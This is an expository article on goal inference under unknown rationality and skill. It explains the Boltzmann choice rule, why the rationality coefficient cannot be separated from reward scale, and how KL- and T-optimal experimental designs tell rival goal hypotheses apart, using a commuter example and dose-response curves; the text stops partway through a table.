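# Unknown rationality and skill in experiments that tell an agent's goals apart

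## Testing for goals when skill is unknown

Goal inference means trying to work out what an agent wants from what it does. The agent can be a person, an animal, a robot or a trained AI system, as long as it chooses among options and prefers some outcomes to others. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists all work on the problem, and computer scientists call one branch of it inverse reinforcement learning. The problem is difficult in all three fields because behaviour depends on both the agent's goal and its skill at pursuing it, and an observer sees only the behaviour.

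When a woman holds out a toy and a baby reaches for it but doesn't get it, she may be teasing, or she may have dropped the toy by accident. Behne, Carpenter and colleagues staged both kinds of failure for infants in *Unwilling versus unable*. Infants of 9, 12 and 18 months were more impatient when the woman was unwilling to give them the toy than when she was unable to, while six-month-olds showed no sign of distinguishing the two. In *Unwilling or unable?*, Völter, Lonardo and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test with 96 pet dogs. A person brought a piece of sausage up to a hole in a transparent panel and then pulled it back, dropped it, or pushed it against a second panel that covered the hole. The dogs got no sausage in any of these trials, but they were more impatient when the person teased them. The researchers had to use failures because when an action succeeds, the goal and the outcome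 match, and nobody can tell which of the two an onlooker is responding to.

Infants and dogs get hints from the way a person's hand moves, since teasing and clumsy movements look different. An experimenter often sees only the outcome and must learn the rest by choosing a good next test. A big soft toy with a handle would help, because a clumsy woman would hand it over and a teasing one would still keep it. A second slippery toy would not help. But the experimenter has to choose the toy before knowing how clumsy the woman is, and a toy that most people can manage may still be too hard for her to hold. If she drops that one too, the experimenter may wrongly conclude that she never meant to give it away.

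### Goal hypotheses, tests and designs

A *goal hypothesis* is a possible goal of the agent, stated precisely enough to assign a number to every outcome. Computer scientists write it as a reward function and economists as a utility function. A *test* is a situation with a fixed set of options that the experimenter presents to the agent, and a trial is one run of a test. A *design* specifies the share of trials for each available test. In their first experiment, Völter and colleagues gave every dog twelve test trials, four each with the teasing, the clumsy and the blocked person, so their design gave each test one third of the trials.

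A *nuisance parameter* is an unknown that affects behaviour but that the experimenter doesn't want to learn for its own sake, such as the woman's clumsiness. In a badly designed experiment, a difference in the nuisance parameter can produce the same behaviour that the experimenter planned to interpret as a difference in goal. More trials would not fix this, as they would if the parameter only added noise to the results.

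### The Boltzmann choice rule

To say anything exact about noisy agents one needs a rule that turns values into choices. Write Q(a) for the value of option a under the agent's goal, with everything that follows from the option included. The standard rule, named after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, makes the probability of an option proportional to exp(βQ(a)):

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b)), with the sum running over all options b.

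With only two options, a and b, this becomes

P(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q(a) − Q(b)))),

so the logarithm of the odds of a over b is simply β times the difference in value. The *rationality coefficient* β measures how strongly choices follow value. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, whatever it wants. As β grows without limit, the agent always takes the best option. In between, with a value difference of 1, the agent takes the better of two options 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3, and at β = 10 it slips about once in 22,000 trials. Some authors prefer the temperature, which is 1/β.

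Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives the Boltzmann rule from two conditions on choice. Better options must be more likely, and the odds between two options must depend only on the difference in their values, regardless of what other options are available. For any three options a, b and c, the odds of a over b multiplied by the odds of b over c must then equal the odds of a over c. The function that turns value differences into odds must therefore turn sums into products, and the only increasing functions that do this are exponentials. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that the same rule describes a person who settles for a good enough result on average, while assuming nothing further about the choice.

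The argument from odds needs at least three options. Pitis points out that with two, many other S-shaped curves satisfy the same conditions, so in a two-option test the formula is only a convenient assumption. The rule also goes wrong when some options are near-copies. Pitis describes a language model that chooses among eleven equally good answers, ten of which paraphrase one another. The rule puts about 91% of the probability on the ten paraphrases, which an observer could mistake for a strong preference.

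### A weak preference or a careless chooser

Suppose a guest chooses tea over coffee on 88% of visits, so the log-odds of choosing tea are about 2. Tea might be worth 2 units more than coffee to the guest, with β equal to 1. It could also be worth only 1 unit more with β equal to 2, or 20 units more with β equal to 0.1. The guest would choose tea equally often in all three cases, despite large differences in how much they care about it.

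This holds for any set of options. If we multiply every reward by a positive number c and divide β by c, the product βQ(a) does not change for any option, so the choice probabilities don't change either. We can therefore learn only the product of β and the value difference from one choice problem. Pitis concludes that it is meaningless to talk about the "right" temperature until someone fixes the scale of the reward.

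Researchers can separate β from the scale of the reward in two ways. One is to build the scale into the goal hypotheses. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which infers how much weight a person gives to several reward features, requires the weights to be non-negative and to add up to 1. The fitted coefficients then add up to β, and their proportions give the weights, provided the comparisons vary enough to expose every feature. The other way is calibration, in which the experimenter has the person pursue a known reward and estimates β from the person's choices. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), by Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, uses this method, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats a calibration reward as a requirement for estimating β. Calibration works well for people who follow instructions. With a dog, or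 with an AI system that may not adopt the goal it is given, the experimenter cannot be sure which reward the agent was pursuing during calibration.

Even when the scale is fixed, assuming the wrong β can lead an experimenter to the wrong goal. Suppose one goal hypothesis puts tea ahead by 2 units and another puts it ahead by 0.5. If the second is true and the guest's β is 1, the log-odds of choosing tea are 0.5. An experimenter who wrongly assumes β = 0.25 will find that the first hypothesis fits perfectly, since 0.25 times 2 is also 0.5, and will mistake the guest's care in choosing for a stronger preference.

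### Noise, foresight and skill

*Competence* here covers everything that limits how well an agent pursues a goal, and β is only part of it. An agent can choose noisily, fail to look far enough ahead, or lack the skill to carry out its choice. These limits affect goal inference quite differently because they produce errors in different directions.

The noise that β describes is symmetric, so in a choice between two options it pulls the probability of each towards 50% and never past it. At any β above zero, the agent still takes the better option more often than the worse one, and enough trials will show which option that is.

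Limited foresight can bias a test of an agent's goals. *Planning depth* is the number of future steps that an agent takes into account when it chooses. If an agent that looks only one step ahead is offered 1 unit now or 3 units two steps later, it compares 1 with 0 and takes the small reward. The higher its β, the more reliably it does so. Its choices look like those of an agent that does not want the larger reward, and more trials only make this pattern clearer.

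Lack of *task skill* also biases the result toward the easier option when one option demands more skill than the other. A person who cannot swim ends up on the near bank every time, whichever bank they prefer. Similarly, the clumsy woman never passes the toy across by accident. The comparison is fair only when both options are equally hard, because poor skill then affects both equally.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove something close to this contrast for a learner who infers a reward from an agent's policy (its choice probabilities in every situation). If the agent follows the Boltzmann rule and the learner assumes the wrong β, the inferred reward is scaled up or down but still ranks all policies correctly, a guarantee that covers no other error. If the learner is wrong about the discount factor (how much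 less the agent values later rewards) or the transition function (what each action leads to), optimising the inferred reward can lead to the wrong behaviour, however small the mistake. The discount factor resembles planning depth, and a learner who overestimates a clumsy agent's grip has the wrong transition function, though neither match is exact.

These worst-case theorems show that the inference fails for some rewards, but an experimenter with two particular goal hypotheses may not encounter those rewards. The positive result about β is also weaker than it looks, because it assumes a learner who knows every choice probability exactly and can answer with a reward on any scale. An experimenter with forty trials and two hypotheses of fixed scale has neither advantage, as the example of the guest with the half-unit taste for tea shows.

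*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that the standard model treats every departure from the reward as random noise and leaves no room for systematic bias. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that noisy rationality cannot account for all the ways people fail to act optimally, and calls for richer models. Ghosal and colleagues nevertheless found, in simulations and with real people, that estimating β improved reward learning even when choices were systematically biased. Both views can be right. A low β makes the learner trust misleading choices less, which often helps, but the learner still cannot treat them as evidence for the rejected option, because no positive β makes the worse option more likely to be chosen.

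Leaning errors can also make the inference impossible if the experimenter puts too few limits on them. With a single known β and unlimited comparisons of fully visible behaviour, the choices determine which policy is optimal, a result that *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) takes from earlier work. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) lets β vary between comparisons, as attention does, and lets the person lean towards one of the options by default, regardless of reward. Any reward then fits any data. If the observed log-odds are 2 and the candidate reward rates the chosen option 1 unit worse than the other, a β of 1 and a leaning of 3 reproduce the log-odds exactly (−1 + 3 = 2). More comparisons of the same kind do not help, since each has its own leaning. The experimenter has to restrict the errors in advance or find tests on which the errors cannot produce the choices that the rival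 goal would.

### Evidence per trial

Choosing between tests requires a measure of how much evidence a trial provides. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is the expected log-likelihood ratio per trial in favour of the true hypothesis over a rival. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If the true goal predicts the left-hand option on 80% of trials and the rival predicts it on 20%, the KL divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.8), or about 0.83 nats. Six such trials provide about 5 nats on average, enough to turn even odds into roughly 150 to 1.

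The figure depends heavily on β. If β falls to a tenth of its value while the two goals and the test stay the same, the predictions move to about 53% and 47%, the KL divergence drops to about 0.01 nats, and the same 5 nats take about 520 trials. An experimenter who does not know β therefore does not know how informative the test is, and may not know which of two tests is more informative.

*Expected information gain* is the expected reduction in uncertainty about a chosen quantity from running a test. Ghosal and colleagues use it to decide what a robot should ask a person next, and compute it as the average KL divergence of the updated belief from the belief before the answer. In the example just given, the uncertainty between two equally likely goals is 0.69 nats. A single trial leaves the experimenter 80% sure of one of them, which reduces the uncertainty to 0.50 nats, so the gain is 0.19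 nats. Unlike the KL divergence between the two goals, the gain depends on what the experimenter believed beforehand, and for two equally likely goals it can never exceed 0.69 nats, however many trials there are. The choice of quantity also matters, because a test that is very informative about β but useless for telling the goals apart will still score highly if the gain is calculated for β and the goal together.

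### Four ways to design without knowing

To tell two models apart, statisticians often score an experimental design by the T-criterion, which is roughly how badly one model fits data generated by the other, even with its parameters set to fit as well as possible. The score usually depends on parameter values that nobody knows yet, and there are four main ways to deal with this.

A *local design* is based on a single assumed value for each unknown, called the nominal value, and is optimal if the assumption is correct. A *Bayesian T-optimal design* maximises the average score over a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the experimenter believes about the unknowns before the first trial. A *standardised maximin design* maximises the lowest ratio, over a stated range of parameter values, between the design's score and the best score attainable at the same value. A *DT-optimal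 design* trades some power to discriminate between the models for more precise estimates of the unknowns.

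## A choice problem with two goals and unknown rationality

A small example shows how an unknown β can spoil a design. A commuter chooses between two routes to work, A and B, and an experimenter wants to know whether the commuter is trying to save money or time. Under goal 1, only the fare matters, and each pound saved is worth 1 unit. Under goal 2, only the journey time matters, and each ten minutes saved is worth 1 unit. The experimenter can change the fares and timetables to create one of three tests. In the same-direction test, A is better under both goals, but by different amounts. In the opposed test, A is better under one goal and B under the other. In the shared test, A is better by the same amount under both goals.

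| Test | Route A compared with B | Goal 1 favours | Goal 2 favours | Chance of A under goal 1 | Chance of A under goal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-direction | £1 cheaper, 30 minutes faster | A by 1 | A by 3 | 73.1% | 95.3% |
| Opposed | 50p cheaper, 5 minutes slower | A by 0.5 | B by 0.5 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| Shared | £1 cheaper, 10 minutes faster | A by 1 | A by 1 | 73.1% | 73.1% |

The percentages come from the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. Suppose the commuter's true goal is to save money and their true β is 1, so the column for goal 1 gives their actual choice probabilities.

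### When β is known

If the experimenter knows that β is 1 whichever goal the commuter has, the evidence per trial follows directly from the table. For the same-direction test the KL divergence is

0.7311 ln(0.7311/0.9526) + 0.2689 ln(0.2689/0.0474) ≈ 0.273 nats.

In the opposed test, the predictions under the two goals mirror each other. Each choice of A adds 0.5 nats in favour of goal 1 and each choice of B subtracts 0.5, for an average of 0.5 × (0.622 − 0.378), or about 0.122 nats per trial. The shared test gives 0 because the predictions are the same under both goals.

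A design's evidence per trial is the average of these figures, weighted by the share of trials each test receives. This average cannot exceed the figure for the best single test, so the local design uses only the same-direction test. About 18 trials then provide 5 nats, or odds of roughly 150 to 1.

### When the rival's β is free

That calculation fixes β at 1 for goal 2, but a commuter who wants to save time may be more or less careful than that. With β = 1/3, a preference of 3 units produces log-odds of 1, so goal 2 predicts that the commuter will take A 73.1% of the time in the same-direction test. Goal 1 makes the same prediction for a commuter who wants to save money, so the test yields 0 nats instead of 0.273. The two goals can be confused here because goal 2 is goal 1 with the stakes tripled. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same confusion for players of competitive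 games.

The opposed test keeps some of its value. At any positive β, someone who wants to save time takes the slower route A less than half the time, while the real commuter takes it 62.2% of the time. Goal 2 comes closest at β = 0, where it predicts 50%, and the remaining divergence is

0.622 ln(0.622/0.5) + 0.378 ln(0.378/0.5) ≈ 0.030 nats.

The shared test stays at 0, since goal 2 with β = 1 still fits it perfectly.

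### The T-criterion and its form for choices

Statisticians had a name for this kind of scoring long before anyone applied it to goals. Atkinson and Fedorov proposed the T-criterion in 1975 for telling two regression models apart, where a regression model predicts an average response at each experimental setting. The experimenter fixes one model, parameters included, as the truth. The other model's parameters remain free. Dette, Melas and Shpilev (2013), in *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs*, write the score of a design ξ in a form equivalent to

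T(ξ) = min over θ of Σ ξ(x) (m(x) − r(x, θ))²,

where ξ(x) is the share of trials at setting x, m is the true model and r is the rival with parameters θ. The minimum means that the rival gets its best possible fit to this particular design. A T-optimal design makes even that best fit as bad as possible. If both models are linear and one is a special case of the other, the same design also maximises the power of the standard F-test, which is the test's chance of detecting that the smaller model is wrong.

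Squared differences suit measurements with constant, bell-shaped noise, but they suit choices less well. Suppose one model says that A has a 50% chance and the other says 60%. The KL divergence is 0.020 nats. If the models say 89% and 99% instead, the gap is still ten percentage points but the divergence is 0.169 nats, because a choice of B would be very surprising under the second prediction. López-Fidalgo, Tommasi and Trandafir (2007), in *An optimal experimental design criterion for discriminating between non-normal models*, therefore replaced the squared difference with the KL divergence:

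K(ξ) = min over θ of Σ ξ(x) KL(m(x) ‖ r(x, θ)).

They called designs that maximise this quantity KL-optimal. The original T-criterion is a special case. Aletti, May and Tommasi (2012) explain in *KL-optimum designs* that maximising K amounts to maximising the power of a test that compares the two models when the rival's parameters take their least favourable values. In the commuter's case, θ is the rival's β, which can be any value from 0 upwards. A design with only same-direction trials scores 0, and one with only opposed trials scores 0.030.

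### Adding a test on which the goals agree

The best design combines the opposed test with the shared test, even though neither goal has an advantage in the shared test. A commuter who takes the slower route on 62% of opposed trials cannot be choosing carefully to save time, so goal 2 can fit those trials only if the commuter pays almost no attention to the choice. The shared test checks whether this is so. An inattentive commuter would take A about half the time even when it is both cheaper and faster, but the real commuter takes it 73% of the time. Fitting the shared trials under goal 2 requires a higher β, which makes goal 2's predictions for the opposed trials worse.

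To find the best proportions, let w be the share of opposed trials, 1 − w the share of shared trials, and b the rival's β. As b rises from 0 to 1, the rival fits the opposed test worse and the shared test better. The best design can include both tests only if the rival fits them equally badly. Otherwise, the experimenter could gain by moving trials to the test with the worse fit. *Optimal discrimination designs* (2009) proves the general condition that a KL-optimal design uses only tests on which the divergence from the best-fitting rival is largest. Here the two divergences are equal at b ≈ 0.306, where each is about 0.052 nats. At that value, goal 2 predicts A on 46.2% of opposed trials and 57.6% of shared trials, while the true rates are 62.2% and 73.1%.

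The second step is to find the shares that make b = 0.306 the rival's best fit. Under the Boltzmann rule, a small increase in b changes the divergence on a test by the rival's value difference times the gap between the predicted and the true probability. The worsening on the opposed test must balance the improvement on the shared test, so

w × 0.5 × (0.622 − 0.462) = (1 − w) × 1 × (0.731 − 0.576).

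This gives w ≈ 0.66, so the best design has about 66% opposed trials and 34% shared trials. It yields 0.052 nats per trial, so reaching 5 nats takes about 96 trials, compared with about 165 using the opposed test alone.

The same-direction test gets no trials. Under goal 2 with b = 0.306, the predicted probability that the commuter takes A on a same-direction trial is 71.4%. The true probability is 73.1%, so the divergence is below 0.001 nats. The test could still replace the shared test as a check on carelessness, but it is less effective. Under goal 2, β has to rise only to 1/3 to fit the same-direction trials perfectly, but it has to rise to 1 to fit the shared trials. The best mixture of opposed and same-direction trials, about 85% to 15%, yields 0.039 nats.

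Aletti and colleagues show how to check a design without solving the whole problem. A mixture of two designs scores at least the weighted average of their scores, so a design that no small change can improve is the best possible. A simple algorithm finds it by repeatedly fitting the rival as well as possible to the current design, then shifting some trials to the test that the rival fits worst. If the experimenter starts with opposed trials only, the rival's best fit is β = 0. Its divergence is then 0.030 nats on the opposed test and 0.111 on the shared test, so the shared test should get some trials. The exact shares matter little, since an even split between opposed and shared trials scores 0.047 nats, about 91% of the best attainable score.

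With this protection, the experimenter can learn less from each trial. If the experimenter knew that β was 1 under both goals, the 66/34 mixture would provide about 0.081 nats per trial, 30% of what the same-direction test provides.

The 66/34 mixture still rests on two assumptions. The first is that the true commuter's β is 1, which makes it a local design. An experimenter who doubts that value can average over a prior instead. The second is that goal 1 is true. López-Fidalgo and Tommasi, in *Optimal experimental design for model selection*, call the assumption of a true model artificial, and in this example it changes which mixture is best. Suppose instead that the commuter is saving time with β = 1, and that goal 1 can be fitted with any β. The 66/34 mixture still gives 0.052 nats, because the predictions for its two tests are symmetric, but a mixture of about 60% opposed and 40% same-direction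 trials gives 0.140 nats. A commuter who wants to save time takes A on 95% of same-direction trials, and goal 1 can match that only with a β of 3, at which it fits the opposed trials very badly. If goal 1 is true, however, the 60/40 mixture gives only 0.031 nats. An experimenter who does not want to assume either goal might prefer the 66/34 mixture, which gives 0.052 nats whichever goal is true, or might use all three tests.

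### A careful commuter mistaken for a hurried one

Ignoring that β can take a different value under the rival goal can do worse than waste trials. Suppose a commuter wants to save money and has a β of 3, and the experimenter has followed the local design and uses only the same-direction test. A difference of 1 unit with β = 3 gives log-odds of 3, so this commuter takes A on 95.3% of trials. Goal 2 predicts exactly this percentage at β = 1.

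An analyst who fixes β at 1 will therefore find that goal 2 fits perfectly and that goal 1, with its prediction of 73.1%, does not. The average gain for the wrong goal is

0.9526 ln(0.9526/0.7311) + 0.0474 ln(0.0474/0.2689) ≈ 0.17 nats per trial.

After 30 trials, the analyst puts the odds that the commuter wants to save time at about 160 to 1. This hypothesis is wrong, but more trials would only raise the odds. The analyst can't detect the error from the data, because the hypothesis fits them as well as any could.

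This mistake can also happen when the commuter's β is lower than 3. With the analyst's β fixed at 1, the evidence in the same-direction test favours goal 2 on average if the commuter takes A on more than 86.8% of trials. A commuter who is saving money does this when their β is above about 1.88. The analyst can also make the opposite mistake, because a commuter who wants to save time but has a β below about 0.63 takes A on fewer than 86.8% of trials, so the evidence favours saving money on average.

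An analyst who estimates β separately under each goal avoids the false conclusion but can't tell from these trials which goal is right. Goal 1 with β = 3 and goal 2 with β = 1 fit equally well, so neither more trials of this kind nor better analysis can separate them. In the opposed test, even an analyst who wrongly fixes β at 1 reaches the right answer. The careful commuter takes A on 81.8% of opposed trials, and each trial adds an average of about 0.32 nats of evidence for goal 1. The opposed test favors the true goal at any β above 0.

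### If a commuter could choose backwards

So far the rival's β could fall to 0 but not below it. An agent with a negative β tends to choose the option that is worse by its own standards. With β = −1, someone who wants to save time would pick the slower route on 62.2% of opposed trials, the same rate as the money-saver, so the opposed test would provide 0 nats toward telling them apart.

The 66/34 mixture still works after this change as long as the same β applies to both tests. A commuter with β = −1 would also choose backwards in the shared test, taking A on only 26.9% of trials, against the true 73.1%. The rival's total misfit has only one minimum, at b = 0.306, so allowing negative values of b does not improve its fit, and the design is still worth 0.052 nats.

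How well the two tests tell the goals apart depends on whether a single β governs both. A commuter might study the timetable closely when the routes involve a trade-off and hardly glance at it otherwise, or the reverse. If the rival may use a separate β for each test, it can set β to 1 in the shared test and 0 in the opposed test, and the shared trials then provide no evidence of the commuter's care in the opposed ones. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* shows that, for agents who do not lean towards either option by default, dividing the observed log-odds by the candidate goal's value difference gives a β that fits the comparison exactly. The formula fails only when the result is negative, which happens when the candidate goal favours the option that the agent takes less often. Apart from exact ties, the comparisons are then evidence only of which option the agent prefers in each pair.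 The opposed test still provides its 0.030 nats if β cannot be negative.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn about an agent's preferences without assuming anything about its competence. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and so contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. Their observer already knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation, so more observation cannot help.

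The theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward, so it produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. In the commuter's case, this planner represents someone who wants to get to work sooner but follows a habit that happens to match the choices of a person saving money. Goal 2 then fits every possible set of choices in all three tests.

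A second construction reverses the sign of the correct reward and gives it to a planner that reverses the sign again before planning as the correct planner would. The two reversals cancel, so this agent behaves the same as the real one but has the opposite goal. A negative β is the simplest case.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out such planners, even if they seem contrived. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that generates it. Any explanation of the behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, and a planner that ignores the reward needs hardly anything more. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a couple of minus signs. The explanation that people would consider correct, by contrast, has to specify the agent's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers can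 influence what people are willing to pay, and a full account would have to say why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

In their simplicity argument, Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate explanations are close to the simplest possible, given a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex, and support this with qualitative arguments. For an experimenter with two goals in mind, however, the one-line theorem is the main problem. In the commuter example, a planner that ignores the goal makes goal 2 fit. Reversing both the planner and the goal does not, because both goals favour A in the shared test, so goal 2 is not the reverse of goal 1.

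This differs from the better-known ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer who knows how the agent plans still cannot recover a unique reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes rewards that differ in every situation but produce identical choices, because any amount added at one step is subtracted at the next. It also reports that an observer can determine the rewards up to a constant by seeing the agent in two environments that work differently enough. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their own problem can remain even if the agent performs many tasks, because an arbitrary planner can make different mistakes in each.

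Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a hand of poker. Alice holds two kings, and the cards on the table give her a full house, which only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which means she stays in and the better hand takes the money. She may want the money and believe that Bob probably doesn't have the tens, because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and believe that he has the tens because he is so confident. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, so the choice between calling and folding is an opposed test, but the call doesn't reveal which goal she has because her beliefs are unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest two ways to find out. One is to read Alice's decision procedure, which works only if the observer knows what its parts mean. The other is to watch her when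 she knows what Bob is holding. The observer would then know her beliefs, but would still have to assume that she acts sensibly on them.

### What an assumption about competence buys

Some assumption about the planner is therefore unavoidable. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they define what counts as approximately rational behaviour and cannot be derived from observation alone. The commuter example shows how much each assumption helps tell the goals apart when the agent has goal 1 and β = 1.

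| Assumption about β | Best design | Nats per trial | Trials for 5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 under either goal | All same-direction | 0.273 | 18 |
| One unknown value for all tests, positive or negative | 66% opposed, 34% shared | 0.052 | 96 |
| A separate unknown value for each test, never negative | All opposed | 0.030 | 165 |
| A separate unknown value for each test, positive or negative | None | 0 | No number is enough |

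A stronger assumption requires fewer trials but makes a wrong conclusion more likely. Assuming that β is exactly 1 cuts the experiment to 18 trials, but leads to the wrong conclusion about the commuter's goal if the commuter is careful. Assuming that β is never negative requires nine times as many trials, and fails only if the commuter tends to choose the worse route by their own standards. People do sometimes choose that way, for instance when they misread a timetable, but the assumption seems safe for a simple choice between two clearly described routes. It is much less safe for a long sequence of decisions or a task that requires skill.

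Skalse and Abate prove a general result that supports the weaker assumption. Suppose a learner assumes that the agent follows the Boltzmann rule, but the agent follows another rule that gives every action a positive probability and always makes the best actions the likeliest. The inferred reward may have the wrong proportions, but the right behaviour is still optimal under it. The learner doesn't need to know the exact shape of the choice curve, only to assume that the agent errs less often than it succeeds. The theorem has the same limits as their result about a wrong β.

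Another option is to calibrate on tasks with known rewards. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes using such tasks to learn how to infer rewards from behaviour, without estimating β first. This replaces the assumption about β with the assumption that the agent pursues unknown goals in the same way as known ones. The shared test does something similar on a small scale, because the experimenter knows which route the commuter should prefer under either goal and can see how reliably the commuter takes it.

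Behaviour can still refute the combination of the two goals and an assumption about β. Suppose the commuter took route A on 62% of opposed trials but only 30% of shared trials. No single β of 0 or more would fit under either goal, so the experimenter would know that something in the setup was wrong. The choice rule might be wrong, or the commuter might want something else, such as a seat by the window.

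## Assumed, averaged and worst-case parameters in telling two response curves apart

The 66/34 mixture of tests for the commuter was the best design only if the commuter's β was 1. Statisticians faced the same problem in telling apart response curves, which describe how a measured effect changes with a dose. The form of the curve corresponds to the goal, and its parameters correspond to competence. When Atkinson and Fedorov introduced the T-criterion in 1975, they suggested averaging over the unknown parameter values or designing for the worst case. Dette and colleagues knew of no rigorous treatment of either idea before their own in 2013.

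### Two curves that differ by an intercept

The Michaelis–Menten curve comes from biochemistry. It gives the speed of a reaction when the substance that an enzyme works on has concentration x:

speed = Vx / (K + x).

The speed is zero at x = 0, rises steeply at first and then levels off towards V. It reaches half of V at concentration K. Pharmacologists describe the effect of a drug at dose x with a very similar curve, called EMAX:

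effect = a + mx / (k + x).

In the EMAX curve, a is the effect at dose zero, such as the improvement patients show on a placebo. The drug can add at most m to this effect, and adds half of m at dose k. If a is zero, the curve is a Michaelis–Menten curve.

Any effect at dose zero would rule out Michaelis–Menten, but Dette and colleagues allow only doses between 1 and 2. The experimenter therefore has to judge from the bend of the curve whether the response would be zero at dose zero. Two doses are too few for this, because the Michaelis–Menten curve has two free parameters, and some choice of them usually matches the EMAX curve exactly at any two doses. The designs in the paper therefore use doses 1, 2 and one in between.

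With EMAX as the true model, the T-criterion leaves the rival's parameters V and K free, but the experimenter has to supply values for EMAX's own parameters a, m and k. *A design criterion for symmetric model discrimination based on flexible nominal sets* describes T-optimality as part local and part minimax for this reason. The criterion protects the experimenter whatever values the rival's parameters take, but gives no protection if the values assumed for the true model are wrong. Other common criteria don't depend on assumed parameter values when the models are linear, but Dette and colleagues point out that the T-criterion still does.

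They calculate how much the best design changes with the assumed values. Rescaling all the effects does not change the best design, so they set m to 1.

| Assumed a | Assumed k | Middle dose | Trials at dose 1 | Trials at middle dose | Trials at dose 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 1.37 | 20.6% | 49.9% | 29.5% |
| −1 | 2 | 1.35 | 17.6% | 49.5% | 32.9% |
| −1/2 | 2 | 1.21 | 4.0% | 58.4% | 37.6% |
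| −1/2 | 1 | 1.59 | 61.9% | 33.6% | 4.5% |
| 1/2 | 2 | 1.40 | 26.0% | 49.8% | 24.2% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.39 | 23.8% | 49.9% | 26.3% |

The assumed values hardly matter when the intercept is positive, but when it is −1/2, changing k from 2 to 1 raises the share of trials at dose 1 from 4% to 62%. At that intercept the EMAX curve crosses zero at dose k, which is one end of the interval when k is 1 and the other end when k is 2, and almost no trials are placed at the end opposite the crossing.

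### The cost of a wrong intercept

T-efficiency measures what a wrong assumption costs. Write φ for the true model's parameters and T(ξ, φ) for the score of design ξ when they are the true values. Then

Eff(ξ, φ) = T(ξ, φ) / max over all designs η of T(η, φ).

An efficiency of 50% means that the experimenter needs about twice as many trials as with the best design for those parameters.

Dette and colleagues took the local design for an intercept of −1/4 and computed its efficiency when the intercept is really −1, assuming the experimenter had m and k right. For k between 3 and 5.5, the efficiency is below 15%, so the experimenter needs about seven times as many trials or more. For k between 2 and 3, or between 5.5 and 6, it is between 15% and 40%. They also write that the efficiency exceeds 50% for k between 0 and 2, but their figure covers only k from 2 to 6. Computing the criterion for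 smaller k only partly supports this claim, giving an efficiency of about 65% at k = 1 but only a little over 40% at k = 2.

The formula for the EMAX curve suggests that the loss is so large because the local design relies on a change of sign that disappears when the intercept is −1. With an intercept of −1/4, the curve crosses zero at dose k/3, which lies between doses 1 and 2 whenever k is between 3 and 6. A Michaelis–Menten curve without a break in that interval cannot change sign there, so the two are easy to tell apart. With an intercept of −1, the EMAX curve is below zero at every dose. It then differs from the Michaelis–Menten curve only slightly in bend, and the experimenter has placed the trials badly for detecting that difference.

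### Averages, worst cases and efficiencies

A Bayesian T-optimal design maximises the average score over a prior π on the true model's parameters:

B(ξ) = ∫ T(ξ, φ) π(dφ).

The prior covers only the true model's parameters, and the rival still gets its best fit at every φ. A prior on the rival's parameters as well would change what the result means. *What Can a Gaussian Process Design Test* (2026) points out that such a test can give a large divergence merely because the intercept the rival needs is improbable under the prior.

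A standardised maximin design maximises the lowest efficiency over a stated range Φ:

M(ξ) = min over φ in Φ of Eff(ξ, φ).

Wiens (2009), in *Robust discrimination designs*, reports that Fedorov suggested a simpler criterion in 1975, which is to maximise the lowest raw discrepancy. But some parameter values make the models nearly identical, and every design scores badly there. If the drug's effect may be tiny, the lowest discrepancy is close to zero for all designs and gives almost no basis for choosing between them. Similarly, if the commuter's true β might be close to 0, the experimenter would be designing for a commuter who chooses almost at random. Dividing by the best attainable score corrects for this, because a design is then penalised for a hard case only if another design would have scored better on it.

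### A flat or a U-shaped response

Dette and colleagues find the designs exactly for a simpler pair of models. In one model, the effect is the same at every dose. In the other, it follows a quadratic curve, which researchers consider in mid-stage drug trials when the response might be U-shaped. With the dose x rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the quadratic curve is a constant plus some multiple of sx + x², where the unknown s can be called the slant. The U is symmetric when s = 0, and the curve only rises or only falls over the whole range when s is above 2 or below −2.

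The best-fitting constant is the average height of the curve over the trials, so the T-criterion is the variance of those heights. It is largest when half the trials are at the curve's lowest point and half are at its highest. An experimenter who assumes a slant of 2 therefore puts half the trials at −1 and half at 1. If the slant is really 0, the curve is equally high at both ends, so a constant fits perfectly, the efficiency is 0, and adding more patients would not help show that the dose matters.

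If a share h of the trials is in the middle and the rest are split evenly between the ends, the score is (1 − h)(h + s²), leaving out a factor for the size of the curve. The best attainable score is (1 + |s|/2)⁴/4 for slants s between −2 and 2, and s² outside that range. These formulas can be used to compare four designs directly for slants between −3 and 3.

| How the experimenter chooses | Trials at −1 | Trials at 0 | Trials at 1 | Average efficiency | Lowest efficiency |
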